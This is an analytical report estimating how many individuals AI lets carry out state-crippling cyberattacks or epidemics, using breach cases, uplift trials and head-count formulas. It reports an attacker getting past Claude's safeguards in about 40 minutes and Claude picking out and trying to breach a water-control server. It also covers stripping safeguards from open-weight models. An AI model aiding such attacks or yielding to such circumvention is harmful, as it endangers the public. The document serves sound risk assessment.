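Gambit attributes about 75% of the remote activity to Claude, and counted more than 5,000 commands that followed from about 1,000 written requests. Claude refused some requests, but the attacker got past its safeguards in about 40 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 sorted the stolen material and produced 2,597 reports on data from 305 servers. OpenAI says its tools refused the requests that broke its rules. Both accounts could be true if a request to summarise documents didn't look criminal.

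The attacker probably wasn't a beginner. Cybersecurity Dive reports that, according to Gambit, the attacker carried out several of the break-ins manually, and so could already get into some government systems without AI doing the work. Large leaks of Mexican government data weren't new, either. In January 2026 a group called Chronus posted data that it said came from more than 25 public institutions and covered 36 million people. *Mexican government disputes 23TB breach claims from Chronus* (2026) reports that Mexico's cybersecurity agency said the data came from earlier breaches, which would mean that other people had already broken in.

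The best evidence of uplift comes from an attack on a water utility serving Monterrey, which Dragos describes in *AI in the Breach*. Dragos protects industrial systems and helped Gambit with this part of the investigation. The attacker showed no meaningful knowledge of industrial control systems and had not set out to attack one. While exploring the utility's office network, Claude found a server that led towards the controls for water and drainage, identified it as a valuable target, and tried to get in but failed.

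Dragos found nothing new in the methods, which anyone could look up. AI mainly saved the attacker time, since Claude wrote in hours the kind of software that would once have taken days or weeks. It also supplied knowledge of a field the attacker didn't understand. AI therefore seems to have let a person with some skill do a team's work, but this case doesn't show that someone with no skill could have done the same.

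Several of the supposed victims deny that they were breached. Mexico's tax authority said it had found no evidence of a breach in its access logs, the electoral institute said it had identified no recent breaches, and the state of Jalisco said that only federal networks were affected. They have an obvious interest in denying a breach, but Gambit also benefits from a dramatic finding because it sells security. Anthropic investigated Gambit's claims and banned the accounts involved. This supports the claim that someone misused Claude, but not every item on the list of losses.

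Even if we accept the whole list, the breach doesn't reach the lowest threshold on the ladder, because none of these accounts describes a public service that stopped for three days. Gambit's chief strategy officer, Curtis Simpson, expected recovery to take weeks to months, and said the attacker could just as easily have deleted all the data and left the systems beyond repair. If he is right, the same person could have passed the lowest threshold and perhaps forced an emergency. But that depends on whether the agencies kept backups the attacker couldn't reach, which nobody outside the agencies seems to know.

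### Cases that involve organised groups

Many of the other documented cases involve organised groups, so they are better evidence of what models can do than of who can use them. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a campaign that the company detected in September 2025. A Chinese state-sponsored group, which Anthropic calls GTG-1002, used Claude for most of the work, targeted about thirty organisations and got into a handful of them. A government's hackers have training, money and legal protection that an individual with the same model lacks.

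Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. They include espionage by a Russian-aligned group against more than 20 organisations and break-ins linked to the criminal gang ShinyHunters, according to CyberScoop. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that in many cases people supervised the AI instead of doing the hacking themselves.

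CyberScoop interprets the report as showing that AI has removed the skill advantage state hackers once had over lone criminals. If true, this would greatly affect the estimate, but cases of espionage and gang crime can't establish it. The most relevant case is a group of Chinese undergraduates who ran a workshop for making exploits, programs that take advantage of software flaws. They weren't professionals, but they probably knew far more about computers than most people do.

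Anthropic also analysed 832 accounts that it banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It concluded that orchestration, meaning how well users organise the AI's work, now separates high-risk users from low-risk ones, and that technical skill no longer does. Orchestration is also a skill, though more people may be able to learn it.

In other cases, AI has taken people further than their own ability would have. Amazon's researchers found that a small group had used widely available AI tools to break into more than 600 security devices across dozens of countries, according to The Star. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, studied intrusions in 2026 that affected Mexican federal ministries and water utilities in Mexico and Ecuador. AI helped the attackers get past problems that had stopped them at first, but they left their own server open to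 the internet, where researchers could read their plans. An attacker who makes mistakes like that may still steal a lot of data, but is more likely to get caught before attacking a well-guarded service if the attack takes months to prepare.

### Who can use the models without effective safeguards

Someone who wants this kind of help can try to get past a closed model's safeguards, as the attacker in Mexico did in 40 minutes. Developers have since made that harder. In OpenAI's tests with prompts designed to defeat safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

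A refusal rate of 91.5% is less reassuring if an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt has an independent 8.5% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of ten succeeds is about 59%. The real figure might be lower, because OpenAI also watches for misuse across conversations and refuses more requests from accounts it considers risky. It might be higher for an attacker who learns from each refusal. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that tighter safeguards may also stop legitimate tasks, including some unrelated to security.

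Users of an open-weight model can avoid these defences, because they can remove the safeguards and no company monitors what they do. In July 2026 AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared two Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with older closed ones. The open models performed about as well as frontier models released four to seven months before them. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

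GLM-5.2 was the better of the two. On short tasks it matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On the 32-step network attack it did as well as Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as the older Opus 4.5. So in July 2026, a person relying on the best open model AISI had tested would have needed the skill to continue an attack after the model got stuck, even against an undefended network.

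AISI estimates that one long attempt on the simulated network costs about $85 with either Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so price excludes hardly anyone. Safeguards hindered the testers very little, as DeepSeek's model only occasionally refused a task and they easily got round its refusals.

If the lag of four to seven months held, open-weight models would match the April version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, and Astra between January and April 2027. But AISI warns that its results don't predict whether open models will repeat the recent jumps in ability. The lag could easily grow if those jumps depended on computing power or methods that the makers of open models don't have.

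### Whether computer attacks can cripple a state

Sceptics can accept all of this and still argue that stolen data and broken computers rarely cripple a state. Governments carry on after losing data, and when their systems fail they restore them from backups or go back to paper. The cases on record mostly support this view. Mexico's government kept working, and so did Costa Rica's, though it lost its tax and customs systems for a time. The attack on Liberia mostly hurt one company.

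Attacks by governments support the sceptics even more strongly. In December 2015 Russian state hackers cut off electricity to more than 200,000 customers in Ukraine, and engineers restored it within hours. In 2017 Russian military intelligence released NotPetya, a program that destroyed data on computers in Ukraine and then around the world. The US government put the total damage at about $10 billion, a thirtieth of the loss needed to pass the income threshold for the United States. If AI only gave individuals the abilities of a state's hackers, they would still fall well short of the higher thresholds in a large country.

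Dragos also says that public discussion of AI and infrastructure has sometimes amplified hype, and that it has not seen real attackers use AI agents to disrupt industrial systems autonomously. The failure in Monterrey is consistent with that, although it is only one attempt.

However, past attacks reflect what attackers wanted as much as what they could do. Thieves want data they can use or sell, and ransomware gangs want a victim who is able to pay, so neither has much reason to permanently destroy a government's systems. States that might do so have to fear retaliation. Someone who wanted only to do damage and didn't mind being caught would lack these reasons to hold back. Few such people are known to have had deep access to a government's computers, so past cases are weak evidence of how much harm they could do.

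Costa Rica lost important services to a computer attack, so the sceptics are also wrong about the lowest threshold. The record gives good reason to think that computer attacks can interrupt a state's services, but little reason to think they can cost a large country 1% of its income or kill tens of thousands of people.

### A worked head count

Now we can attempt a number. Let the harm be the failure of a government service for at least three days, and let the date be late 2026. We want to count the people who could cause it with AI but could not have done so without it. The count is a product of four inputs:

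head count = users × access × skill × target

"Users" are people who regularly use AI agents for computer work. "Access" is the share of users who could get help from a capable model without effective safeguards. "Skill" is the share of those with access who know enough to direct an attack, but not enough to carry it out unaided. "Target" is the share of that last group who would have at least an even chance of success within a year against the state they had in mind.

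| Input | Low | Middle | High | Measured or assumed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models (not multiplied) | 7 months | 5 months | 4 months | measured |
| Users | 10 million | 30 million | 100 million | assumed |
| Access | 10% | 30% | 60% | assumed |
| Skill | 1% | 3% | 10% | assumed |
| Target: small state | 10% | 30% | 50% | assumed |
| Target: large state | 1% | 3% | 10% | assumed |
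| **Head count, small state** | **1,000** | **about 80,000** | **3 million** | calculated |
| **Head count, large state** | **100** | **about 8,000** | **600,000** | calculated |

Every input we multiply is an assumption, and the measurements only help us choose it. We can infer from the lag how good a model people can run without safeguards, but not how many people would know how to use it. AISI's success rates of three to six in ten come from an undefended network with access already provided, so a success share much above 50% is hard to justify even for a small state. We can't replace the assumption about skill with the count of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned, because one person can hold several accounts and many of the account holders may have had no chance of harming a state.

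The middle case is more plausible than the low or high case, each of which assumes that all four inputs are wrong in the same direction. If the errors are independent, some should cancel out. The middle case could still be wrong by a factor of ten.

In 2020, perhaps tens of thousands of people could already interrupt a small state's services, and perhaps a few thousand could interrupt a large state's. In the middle case, AI adds about 80,000 people to the first group and about 8,000 to the second. This makes each group a few times larger, at a level of harm that many individuals could already cause.

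The guesses for 2020 imply that roughly one in a hundred of the people who could stop a service could also do enough damage to force a national emergency. If the same ratio applies to the people AI adds, the middle case gives about 800 people who could force an emergency in a small state and 80 in a large one. We have no similar ratio for a loss of 1% of a large state's income, or for tens of thousands of deaths, because no computer attack has caused either, even with a government behind it. The evidence gives no good reason to raise the earlier guess of between zero and 100 people.

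The skill input could quickly change this estimate. If an open-weight model matches Astra in 2027, and users can give it a general goal and leave the rest to it, the share of people with enough skill would rise from 3% towards 100%. With the other middle inputs unchanged, the head count for a large state would go from about 8,000 to 270,000. But the last input would probably change too, because defenders would also have such models. If they used them to cut the share of people with an even chance against a large state from 3% to 0.1%, the head count would be about 9,000, close to the original estimate.

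## Estimate how many people AI enables to cause a biological catastrophe

No computer attack is known to have killed tens of thousands of people, but epidemics have killed millions. So if AI enables individuals to commit mass killing, contagious disease is the most likely means. Amodei worries about biology far more than about any other destructive use of AI. An epidemic also crosses borders, so a single estimate of how many people could start one applies to nearly every state. This number is harder to estimate than the number for computer attacks because somebody has to do the laboratory work by hand, and a language model can only advise them.

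### Esvelt's two head counts

The usual starting point is a pair of estimates that Esvelt made before AI models could help anyone much. For the earlier one, Esvelt, in *Pandemic virus prediction and the proliferation of accessible weapons of mass destruction*, his testimony to the US Congress in December 2021, took the two million or more people who had earned a doctorate in the life sciences or bioengineering over 30 years. He assumed that one in twenty had relevant laboratory training, and that one in twenty of those was skilled enough to assemble a virus from published instructions:

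2,000,000 × 1/20 × 1/20 = 5,000

In 2022 Esvelt started from virologists instead. The United States had awarded about 2,500 doctorates in virology in 20 years. He reckoned that at least three times as many scientists in related fields also work with viruses, and that the country trains about a third of such scientists worldwide:

(2,500 + 7,500) × 3 = 30,000

The table shows how far each result moves when we change one assumption and leave the others alone.

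| Estimate | Change | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | none | 5,000 |
| 2021 | one in ten has relevant training | 10,000 |
| 2021 | one in five of the trained is skilled enough | 20,000 |
| 2021 | one in a hundred of the trained is skilled enough | 1,000 |
| 2022 | none | 30,000 |
| 2022 | related fields add ten times as many people as virology | 82,500 |
| 2022 | related fields add only as many people as virology | 15,000 |
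| 2022 | the United States trains half the world's supply | 20,000 |
| 2022 | one in twenty of those counted is skilled enough | 1,500 |

The last row matters most. In 2021 Esvelt assumed that 95% of people with the right training couldn't do the work, but in 2022 he treated everyone he counted as able to do it. The two estimates would agree if about 30% of trained people were skilled enough, but he had no measurement of that share in either year. Both totals include people who have retired or left the laboratory, and leave out people without doctorates. (In 2021 he thought there might be about as many capable technicians and students as capable people with doctorates, which would raise 5,000 to about 10,000.) His reasoning is therefore compatible with anything from about 1,000 people to about 80,000.

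Even if Esvelt's figure were correct, it would cover only people who could make a virus. Someone who makes one may still have little chance of killing 10,000 people with it.

### The missing virus

A graph in Esvelt's 2022 paper compares the number of people with access to nuclear weapons with the number who could obtain the 1918 influenza virus within three months. That virus killed tens of millions of people. According to Esvelt, as soon as scientists published its genome, more people had access to the virus than had the authority to launch nuclear weapons. Readers could easily take this comparison to mean that thousands of individuals already have the destructive power of a nuclear state.

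Esvelt rules that out in his own caption, where he notes that the 1918 virus is unlikely to cause a pandemic today because people already have immunity to related strains. The graph therefore compares working weapons to a virus that probably wouldn't spread and kill as it did in 1918. Although the graph is good evidence that access to viruses has spread, it only weakly supports the claim that more people can kill on that scale.

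His head counts are similarly conditional, because in 2022 nobody publicly knew of a virus likely to cause a new pandemic. In his testimony a year earlier, he put the number of people with access to a credible pandemic weapon at zero, as far as anyone knew. He also did not think a terrorist could easily find one. He estimated that nature contains millions of viruses, of which probably only a few hundred could cause a pandemic. Leading scientists had already spent well over $100 million looking for them without finding a truly credible threat.

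The condition may no longer hold. Esvelt doesn't seem to have withdrawn his statement, and in 2023 the US government ended a virus-hunting programme of the kind he feared would identify such a virus. But the statement is four years old and describes what had been published at the time. A single new paper could make it false, and so could an AI model that helped someone find or design a suitable virus without such a paper.

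### Skill that people learn only by practice

A different objection is that written instructions aren't enough without tacit knowledge, meaning skills that people find hard to put into words and learn mainly through practice, such as noticing that cells look unhealthy before any instrument shows it. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who studies weapons proliferation, argues in *Barriers to Bioweapons* that the need for this knowledge has been a main obstacle to biological weapons, along with the difficulty of organising people who each have part of it. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people and still struggled to move working methods from one site to another. Kathleen Vogel similarly criticises American intelligence analysts in *Phantom Menace or Looming Danger?* for concentrating on materials and equipment and neglecting how scientists get experiments to work.

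Aum Shinrikyo's record supports them. The cult had money, and a graduate-trained virologist ran its biological programme, but it is not known to have killed anyone with a biological weapon. Esvelt cites the same virologist as evidence for his own side, because the man shows that a skilled person can also want to commit mass murder. He thinks someone with that training and those resources could do far more today.

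His main reply to the objection is that scientists now write protocols so that others can repeat their work without tacit knowledge. According to figures he cites, a typical advance from a leading laboratory takes one year to reach other laboratories, five years to reach undergraduates and people with moderate skills, and 12 or 13 years to reach high-school students.

This is good evidence that techniques get easier, but it doesn't show that tacit knowledge has stopped mattering. Undergraduates usually work beside a supervisor who can see what they are doing wrong, so they may be learning tacit knowledge from the supervisor. A person working alone and in secret wouldn't have that help.

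Scientists at SecureBio, a non-profit that Esvelt co-founded, have since given a better reply. In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue that “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, but needs years to learn to diagnose an unfamiliar failure. In their view, the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills. They add that American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical sciences in 2022 alone.

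Those degrees show that many people can learn basic laboratory work, but the dispute is over whether that is enough. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist quoted in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism*, thinks that making a virus is harder than the recipe suggests. The article describes working out why a delicate experiment failed as an essential skill that textbooks alone cannot teach.

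The objection also weakens Esvelt's head counts much less than it weakens the claim about AI. He tried to count people who had already spent years in laboratories, so most of them would have the tacit knowledge. The claim about AI concerns people without that experience, and we can test whether a model can make up for their lack of tacit knowledge.

### A trial with 153 novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues ran the largest public test of this kind in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The other 76 could use the internet but not AI. The models ran without safety classifiers.

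The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory in the summer of 2025, for 39 sessions of four hours each. The organisers gave them goals but no instructions, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a stock list that included irrelevant ones. The five tasks modelled parts of making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the virus the participants tried to produce isn't known to cause disease. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks.

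Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). A difference of one person is too small to show which group did better. But the low success rate among people with AI does show that it didn't turn the typical novice into someone who could do the work.

The trial was too small to establish that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. They later calculated that, because so few people succeeded in either group, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

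The researchers also combined the results of all five tasks in a statistical model, which estimated an uplift of 1.42 times for a typical task. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so it includes no effect (1.0) and a doubling, but not a tripling. The estimated probability that AI helps at all was about 86%. The researchers devised this analysis after the trial, when the low completion rates were already clear, so it deserves less weight than the planned comparison.

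There were other signs of a modest benefit. The AI group was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. 69% of them succeeded at keeping human cells alive, compared with 55% of the others, and they did it about six days sooner. But people who used AI more didn't do better at this task, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. That is roughly what we'd expect if much of the skill people lack is easier to show than to describe.

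The results also count against the strongest version of the tacit-knowledge objection. More than half of the people without AI taught themselves to grow cells in a few weeks. The researchers had expected this to be difficult because people traditionally learn the necessary skills from a mentor.

An actual attacker would have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory and join the tasks into one project, none of which the trial required, and some of the trial's tasks were simpler than the real ones. But a determined attacker would also have some advantages over the participants, such as being able to work for longer than eight weeks, study at home and get better at using the models.

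### How this fits with Anthropic's claims

Amodei's statement that models were perhaps doubling or tripling the likelihood of success also refers to mid-2025, so it seems to conflict with the trial. He doesn't identify the measurements behind it, but they may come from an experiment that Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) describes. Anthropic gave groups of eight to ten people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring biological weapons. One group had basic internet resources, and another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. Graders from the consulting firm Deloitte scored the plans.

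An experiment like this measures the quality of a plan, and a person can write a much better plan without getting any better at laboratory work. Other results also show AI helping more with computer-based tasks than with physical ones. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet on a set of computer-based biology tasks. That ratio is well above the top of the interval that Hong and colleagues estimated for physical tasks.

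Anthropic has since made a stronger statement about newer models. Its policy defines two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for existing kinds of weapon and CB-2 for new ones. According to the summary in *CB Threat Models*, a model reaches CB-1 if it can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as a first degree in science or engineering, make or obtain weapons that could do catastrophic damage, and then use them. MCNAIR, which reviewed Anthropic's evidence on an earlier model, describes the CB-2 question as whether a model could replace the extremely specialised expertise that a well-resourced team would need.

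Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2, because it still has weaknesses that limit how far it can replace scarce human experts. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons, so comparing this verdict with those on earlier models requires care.

Treating a model as having reached CB-1 is partly a precaution. In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all strengthened their safeguards because they could no longer rule out that their models would help people with little scientific training to develop biological weapons, according to Hindustan Times. That doesn't show that the models would do so, and no company has shown a novice making a weapon with its model's help, since it would be indefensible to try. Anthropic also has commercial reasons to describe its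 models as powerful, but the classification isn't simply an advertisement, because the extra safeguards cost the company money and annoy some legitimate users.

These claims could all be true together. Suppose AI raises a novice's chance of completing a biological weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 3 in 1,000. Amodei would be right that the likelihood had tripled, and Anthropic could reasonably call that significant help, given what is at stake. A trial with 153 people would most likely produce no successes in either group. The number of people AI enables wouldn't change, because no novice would have close to an even chance of success.

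The example also shows that the head count leaves out people who each have a small chance of success. If a million people with these odds all tried, the expected number of successes would rise from 1,000 to 3,000, although none of them would count as capable. Almost nobody tries, but a large number of such people can still be dangerous.

### Evidence about newer models

The models in the trial are now more than a year old, and the trial's records suggest that the models' mistakes mattered. In *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a joint analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) re-examined DNA assembly, the core task on which the AI group had done no better than the others. Of the 77 people with AI, 60 got far enough to request materials, and the original analysis recorded that 56 of them requested the right ones. Since only 12 went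 on to succeed, poor lab technique seemed to be the main problem.

However, Rodriguez and colleagues found from the participants' notebooks that only 29 people had used the right materials and a suitable method in their final attempt. Many of the others had followed wrong advice from the models. Among these 29, the success rate for the physical work was 41%. If all 60 participants had received good advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because people who spotted the right materials may also have been more careful workers.

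They report that 2026 models no longer make several of these mistakes and cope better with badly written questions, which makes a larger uplift plausible in a new trial. But these improvements concern the computer-based part of one task, where we expect AI to improve fastest. We can't infer from them how many people would go on to complete the other core tasks.

Better models may also help novices less than the models' test scores suggest. On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of troubleshooting questions, recent models alone scored 55% to 61%, while novices using AI scored 28%, according to Hindustan Times. (Leading experts averaged 22% on the portions they took.) The novices probably had older models, which would explain part of the gap. Some of it may come from people asking the wrong question or rejecting a correct answer.

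The only directly relevant trial of 2026 models was small and involved no laboratory work. Reflection, in its *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026), tested whether novices would write a better plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus with its new model, Beam, than with Kimi K3, an existing open-weight model. Graders looked for 14 features that a workable plan should have. Reflection concluded that neither model offers novices material uplift.

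That conclusion is stronger than the evidence. Reflection notes that the sample was small and had one significant outlier, and such an experiment can easily miss a real effect. The experiment also compared two AI models, so it can show whether releasing Beam makes things worse, but not how much either model helps compared with a search engine.

Reflection says it is in the early stages of laboratory trials for more capable models, but nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models. Time is a bigger obstacle than money. METR (2026) puts the cost of the 2025 trial at $1.9 million, which is little for an AI company, but the trial took four people more than a year. At that pace, each trial's results will be about models that developers have already replaced.

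### A rough head count

We can now try to estimate how many people in late 2026 will meet the even-chance standard for causing an epidemic that kills at least 10,000 people. The estimate depends most on whether the public knows of a virus that would cause one, so we need a separate count for each case. Neither count allows for how AI may improve screening or pandemic defences.

Suppose first that Esvelt's condition still holds. Then the skilled people he counted have no suitable virus to make, and the earlier guess of between zero and 100 people stands. A model that teaches laboratory technique would add hardly anyone, because people who already have the technique still lack a suitable virus. To add many people, a model would also have to supply the virus, which is close to what Anthropic means by CB-2.

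Now suppose someone has published a suitable virus. Esvelt's range of 5,000 to 30,000 is then a reasonable guess for how many people could act without AI, though it is probably too high if we count only people with at least an even chance of success. We can estimate how many people AI adds by multiplying three assumptions. Perhaps 100 million people have a degree in science or engineering. Perhaps one in ten of them could get a capable enough model without effective safeguards and use it well. Perhaps AI would raise the chance of success from poor to even for one in a thousand of those. That gives 10,000 people.

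The one in a thousand is the weakest of the three figures. The trial is compatible with a share of zero, since about as many people succeeded on the main measure without AI. For the same reason, the four successes in the AI group don't justify a figure of 5%, and participants also had materials, equipment and simplified tasks. On the other hand, 2026 models give better advice, and a year is much longer than the trial's eight weeks. If we raise the share to one in a hundred and assume that three people in ten have access, the result is 300,000 people.

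| Who | No suitable virus publicly known | Suitable virus publicly known |
|---|---|---|
| Capable without AI | 0–100 (guess) | 5,000–30,000 (Esvelt, probably high) |
| Added by AI in late 2026 | close to 0 (guess) | 0–300,000, middle guess 10,000 |

So the claim that AI has already given tens of thousands of people the power to kill on this scale is true only if a suitable virus is publicly known and AI helps novices in the laboratory much more than it did in 2025. There is no good public evidence for either. The virus matters more, because publishing one would raise the number of people with this power from under 100 to several thousand, even without AI.

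## Estimate how many capable people would try

Almost every adult could kill someone with a kitchen knife, but hardly anyone does. To estimate how often people would harm a state, we need to know how many could do it and how many of them would try in a given year. Nobody can measure the second number directly.

### The attack formula

Let N be the head count, a the yearly rate at which a capable person tries, s the chance that an attempt succeeds, and T the number of years. The chance of at least one successful attack is:

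P = 1 − exp(−N·a·s·T)

This formula extends the earlier one, 1 − (1 − p)^N, to allow for failed attempts and a period of years. If the period is divided into days, each capable person has a chance of a·s/365 of making a successful attempt on a given day. If people act independently, the chance that none of the N people succeeds on any of the 365·T days is (1 − a·s/365)^(365·N·T). When the daily chance is tiny, this is almost exactly exp(−N·a·s·T), so P is almost exactly 1 − exp(−N·a·s·T).

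Suppose that a·s is one in a million and T is ten years. I chose one in a million only for illustration.

| Head count (N) | Expected successes in ten years | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.01% |
| 30,000 | 0.3 | 26% |
| 1,000,000 | 10 | over 99.9% |

The result depends only on the product of the four quantities, so a tenfold error in the motive rate matters as much as a tenfold error in the number of capable people. If a·s were one in a hundred million and there were a million capable people, the chance over the decade would be about 10%.

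### Whether skilled people are less likely to attack

The formula uses one average rate for everyone, but Amodei argues that ability and motive may be negatively correlated. Someone who could release a plague today probably has a doctorate in molecular biology, a promising career and a disciplined personality. That person has a lot to lose and is unlikely to want to kill huge numbers of strangers. A disturbed loner might want to, but usually lacks the skill. If AI gives the loner a virologist's ability, it breaks the correlation, and the newly capable people will be more dangerous on average than those who already had the ability.

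Suppose 30,000 trained people each have a one in ten million chance of attempting an attack in a given year. Then 970,000 newly capable people join them, each with a one in a million chance. The number of capable people rises about 33-fold, but expected attempts rise more than 300-fold, from 0.003 a year, or about one every 330 years, to about 0.97 a year.

Many terrorists are fairly well educated, which seems to count against Amodei's view. He replies that if an attack takes a lot of ability, the people who succeed at it must be able, even if able people rarely want to attack. He expects less able people to join in once less ability is needed, as they already do in school shootings. This reply is sound, but it also means that we can't learn from successful attackers whether able people are more or less likely to want to attack. We would need to know how often skilled and unskilled people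 want to commit the same crime.

Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, assumes the opposite correlation. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (2025), he estimates how many of every million people able to make a virus would spend at least a month of a given year trying to cause an epidemic. His figures are 0.3 for people with doctorates in laboratory biology, 0.03 for people with a first degree in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 0.01 for everyone else. He reasons that biologists are more aware of the option, and that people are more likely to start a project if they expect it to work.

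The two views can be reconciled, because Amodei is describing who wants to kill, while Righetti is estimating who would attempt this particular method. A loner who wants to start a plague but expects to fail has the motive Amodei describes but adds nothing to Righetti's rate. AI could lead some of these people to expect success, so the rate among novices should rise. Righetti doubles it for people without biology doctorates, but by Amodei's argument it could rise much more.

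The table applies three assumptions to the same growth from 30,000 capable people to a million. For Righetti's view, I use his rate for biologists and his doubled rate for people with a first degree.

| Assumption | Rate among trained people (per million a year) | Rate among newly capable people (per million a year) | Expected attempts a year, before and after | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correlation | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.003 → 0.1 | 33-fold |
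| Skilled people less likely to try | 0.1 | 1 | 0.003 → 0.97 | 324-fold |
| Skilled people more likely to try (Righetti) | 0.3 | 0.06 | 0.009 → 0.067 | 7-fold |

A million capable people would therefore make between one attempt every 15 years and one attempt a year, depending on an assumption that nobody has tested.

### What we know about the motive rate

David Manheim, who works on catastrophic risks, says in Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* that we should start by asking why there is so little terrorism. Any estimate of the share of capable people who would try has to be consistent with how rare attacks are.

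In describing the apocalyptic residual, Bostrom argues that people vary so much that some small fraction would choose almost any action, however immoral or self-defeating. Their reasons could include hatred, nihilism, revenge, delusion or extortion. Such people exist. In May 2025, according to the authorities, a man who believed that nobody should be born used an AI chat program to research explosives and then bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, killing only himself. But Bostrom's argument doesn't establish how large the fraction is, and it could be too small to matter. If it were one in a hundred billion, it probably wouldn't include anyone alive today.

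To put a number on the rate, Righetti compares epidemic terrorism with several other things:

- **Past attempts to get biological weapons.** A database lists 13 cases between 1993 and 2024. He judges that about two people with science or engineering degrees might have pursued an epidemic virus if they could, which he converts to 0.01 per million a year.
- **Plots to assassinate American presidents.** He takes a rate of about 0.1 per million a year from these.
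- **Extreme beliefs.** He multiplies the number of people whose ideology might favour an epidemic by the share of extremists who turn violent. This gives between 0.00002 and 0.01 per million, which he treats as a lower bound.
- **Forecasts by experts and skilled forecasters.** These run as high as 100 per million, and he suspects that some people misread the question.

Righetti's figure for assassinations looks too high. He counts about 32 plots in 400 million person-years, but Americans have lived roughly 20 billion person-years since 1945. Unless he meant only a small group of Americans, the rate should be about 0.002 per million, about fifty times lower than his.

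Public records can also make the rate look too low. Righetti found about eight public incidents involving the poison ricin in the United States this century, or roughly one every three years. Some experts told him that more than ten people a year actually intend to use it.

Airline pilots are another comparison, because they are skilled, have good careers and could kill a hundred people on any working day. In the 30 years to 2023, investigators blamed about five airliner crashes on a pilot's deliberate act, though others dispute some of those findings. If there were 200,000 airline pilots on average, that is about 0.8 per million pilots a year, close to the one in a million I used above. But a pilot can crash an aeroplane within minutes, and most of these pilots probably wanted mainly to die. Far fewer people would spend a year secretly preparing a mass murder. Still, the comparison shows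 that having a lot to lose doesn't reduce the rate to zero.

### Aum Shinrikyo and Seiichi Endo

People who think the motive rate is high enough to worry about usually cite Aum Shinrikyo, a cult that Shoko Asahara founded in the 1980s. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, Esvelt says members hid an accidental death and then murdered people who got in their way. By his account, Asahara came to believe that an apocalypse was inevitable, and that it would be more humane to bring it about so that the enlightened could build a better world. The cult bought a uranium mine and started chemical and biological weapons programmes.

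Seiichi Endo, a virologist trained at Kyoto University, ran the biological programme. He joined the cult in 1987, started the programme in 1990 and worked for the cult until his arrest in 1995. Asahara led the cult, though Amodei calls Endo its leader. Esvelt says that on a trip to Africa, Endo hoped to find someone infected with Ebola so that he could spread the virus, "at least as a passing thought".

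In *Delay, Detect, Defend*, Esvelt uses the case of Endo to estimate how likely someone would be to deliberately release a pandemic virus once a suitable one is publicly known. He calls a 1% chance per year "quite conservative". In Asterisk's *How to Prevent the Next Pandemic*, he gives a range of 0.5% to 3% per year. He says this is hard to judge because he knows of only one person in history who would definitely have done it.

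One such person in 50 years would give a rate of 2% a year, in the middle of Esvelt's range. But a single case is very weak evidence. If such people appear at random at a constant rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 0.05% to 11% a year.

The choice of 50 years is also arbitrary. One case gives about 2.6% a year if we start counting when Endo joined the cult, but 0.8% if we start in 1900. Choosing a window because it contains a striking case tends to make such cases look common.

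Endo may also not be an example of the people we are trying to count. He had the money and help of a large organisation, so he wasn't a capable individual as I have defined one. And a passing thought about Ebola doesn't show that he would have released a virus that might kill his own family. Esvelt may be right that he would have, but nobody can check.

On the other hand, there may have been more people like Endo than we know of, because someone who would have released a virus but never saw a way to get one leaves no record of it. Esvelt's possible example is Ted Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber, who wanted to bring down industrial society and wrote about the "immense power of biotechnology". Esvelt thinks a modern Kaczynski would train in virology. But Kaczynski killed three people in 17 years and mostly chose his targets, so the idea that he would have wanted a plague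 is a guess.

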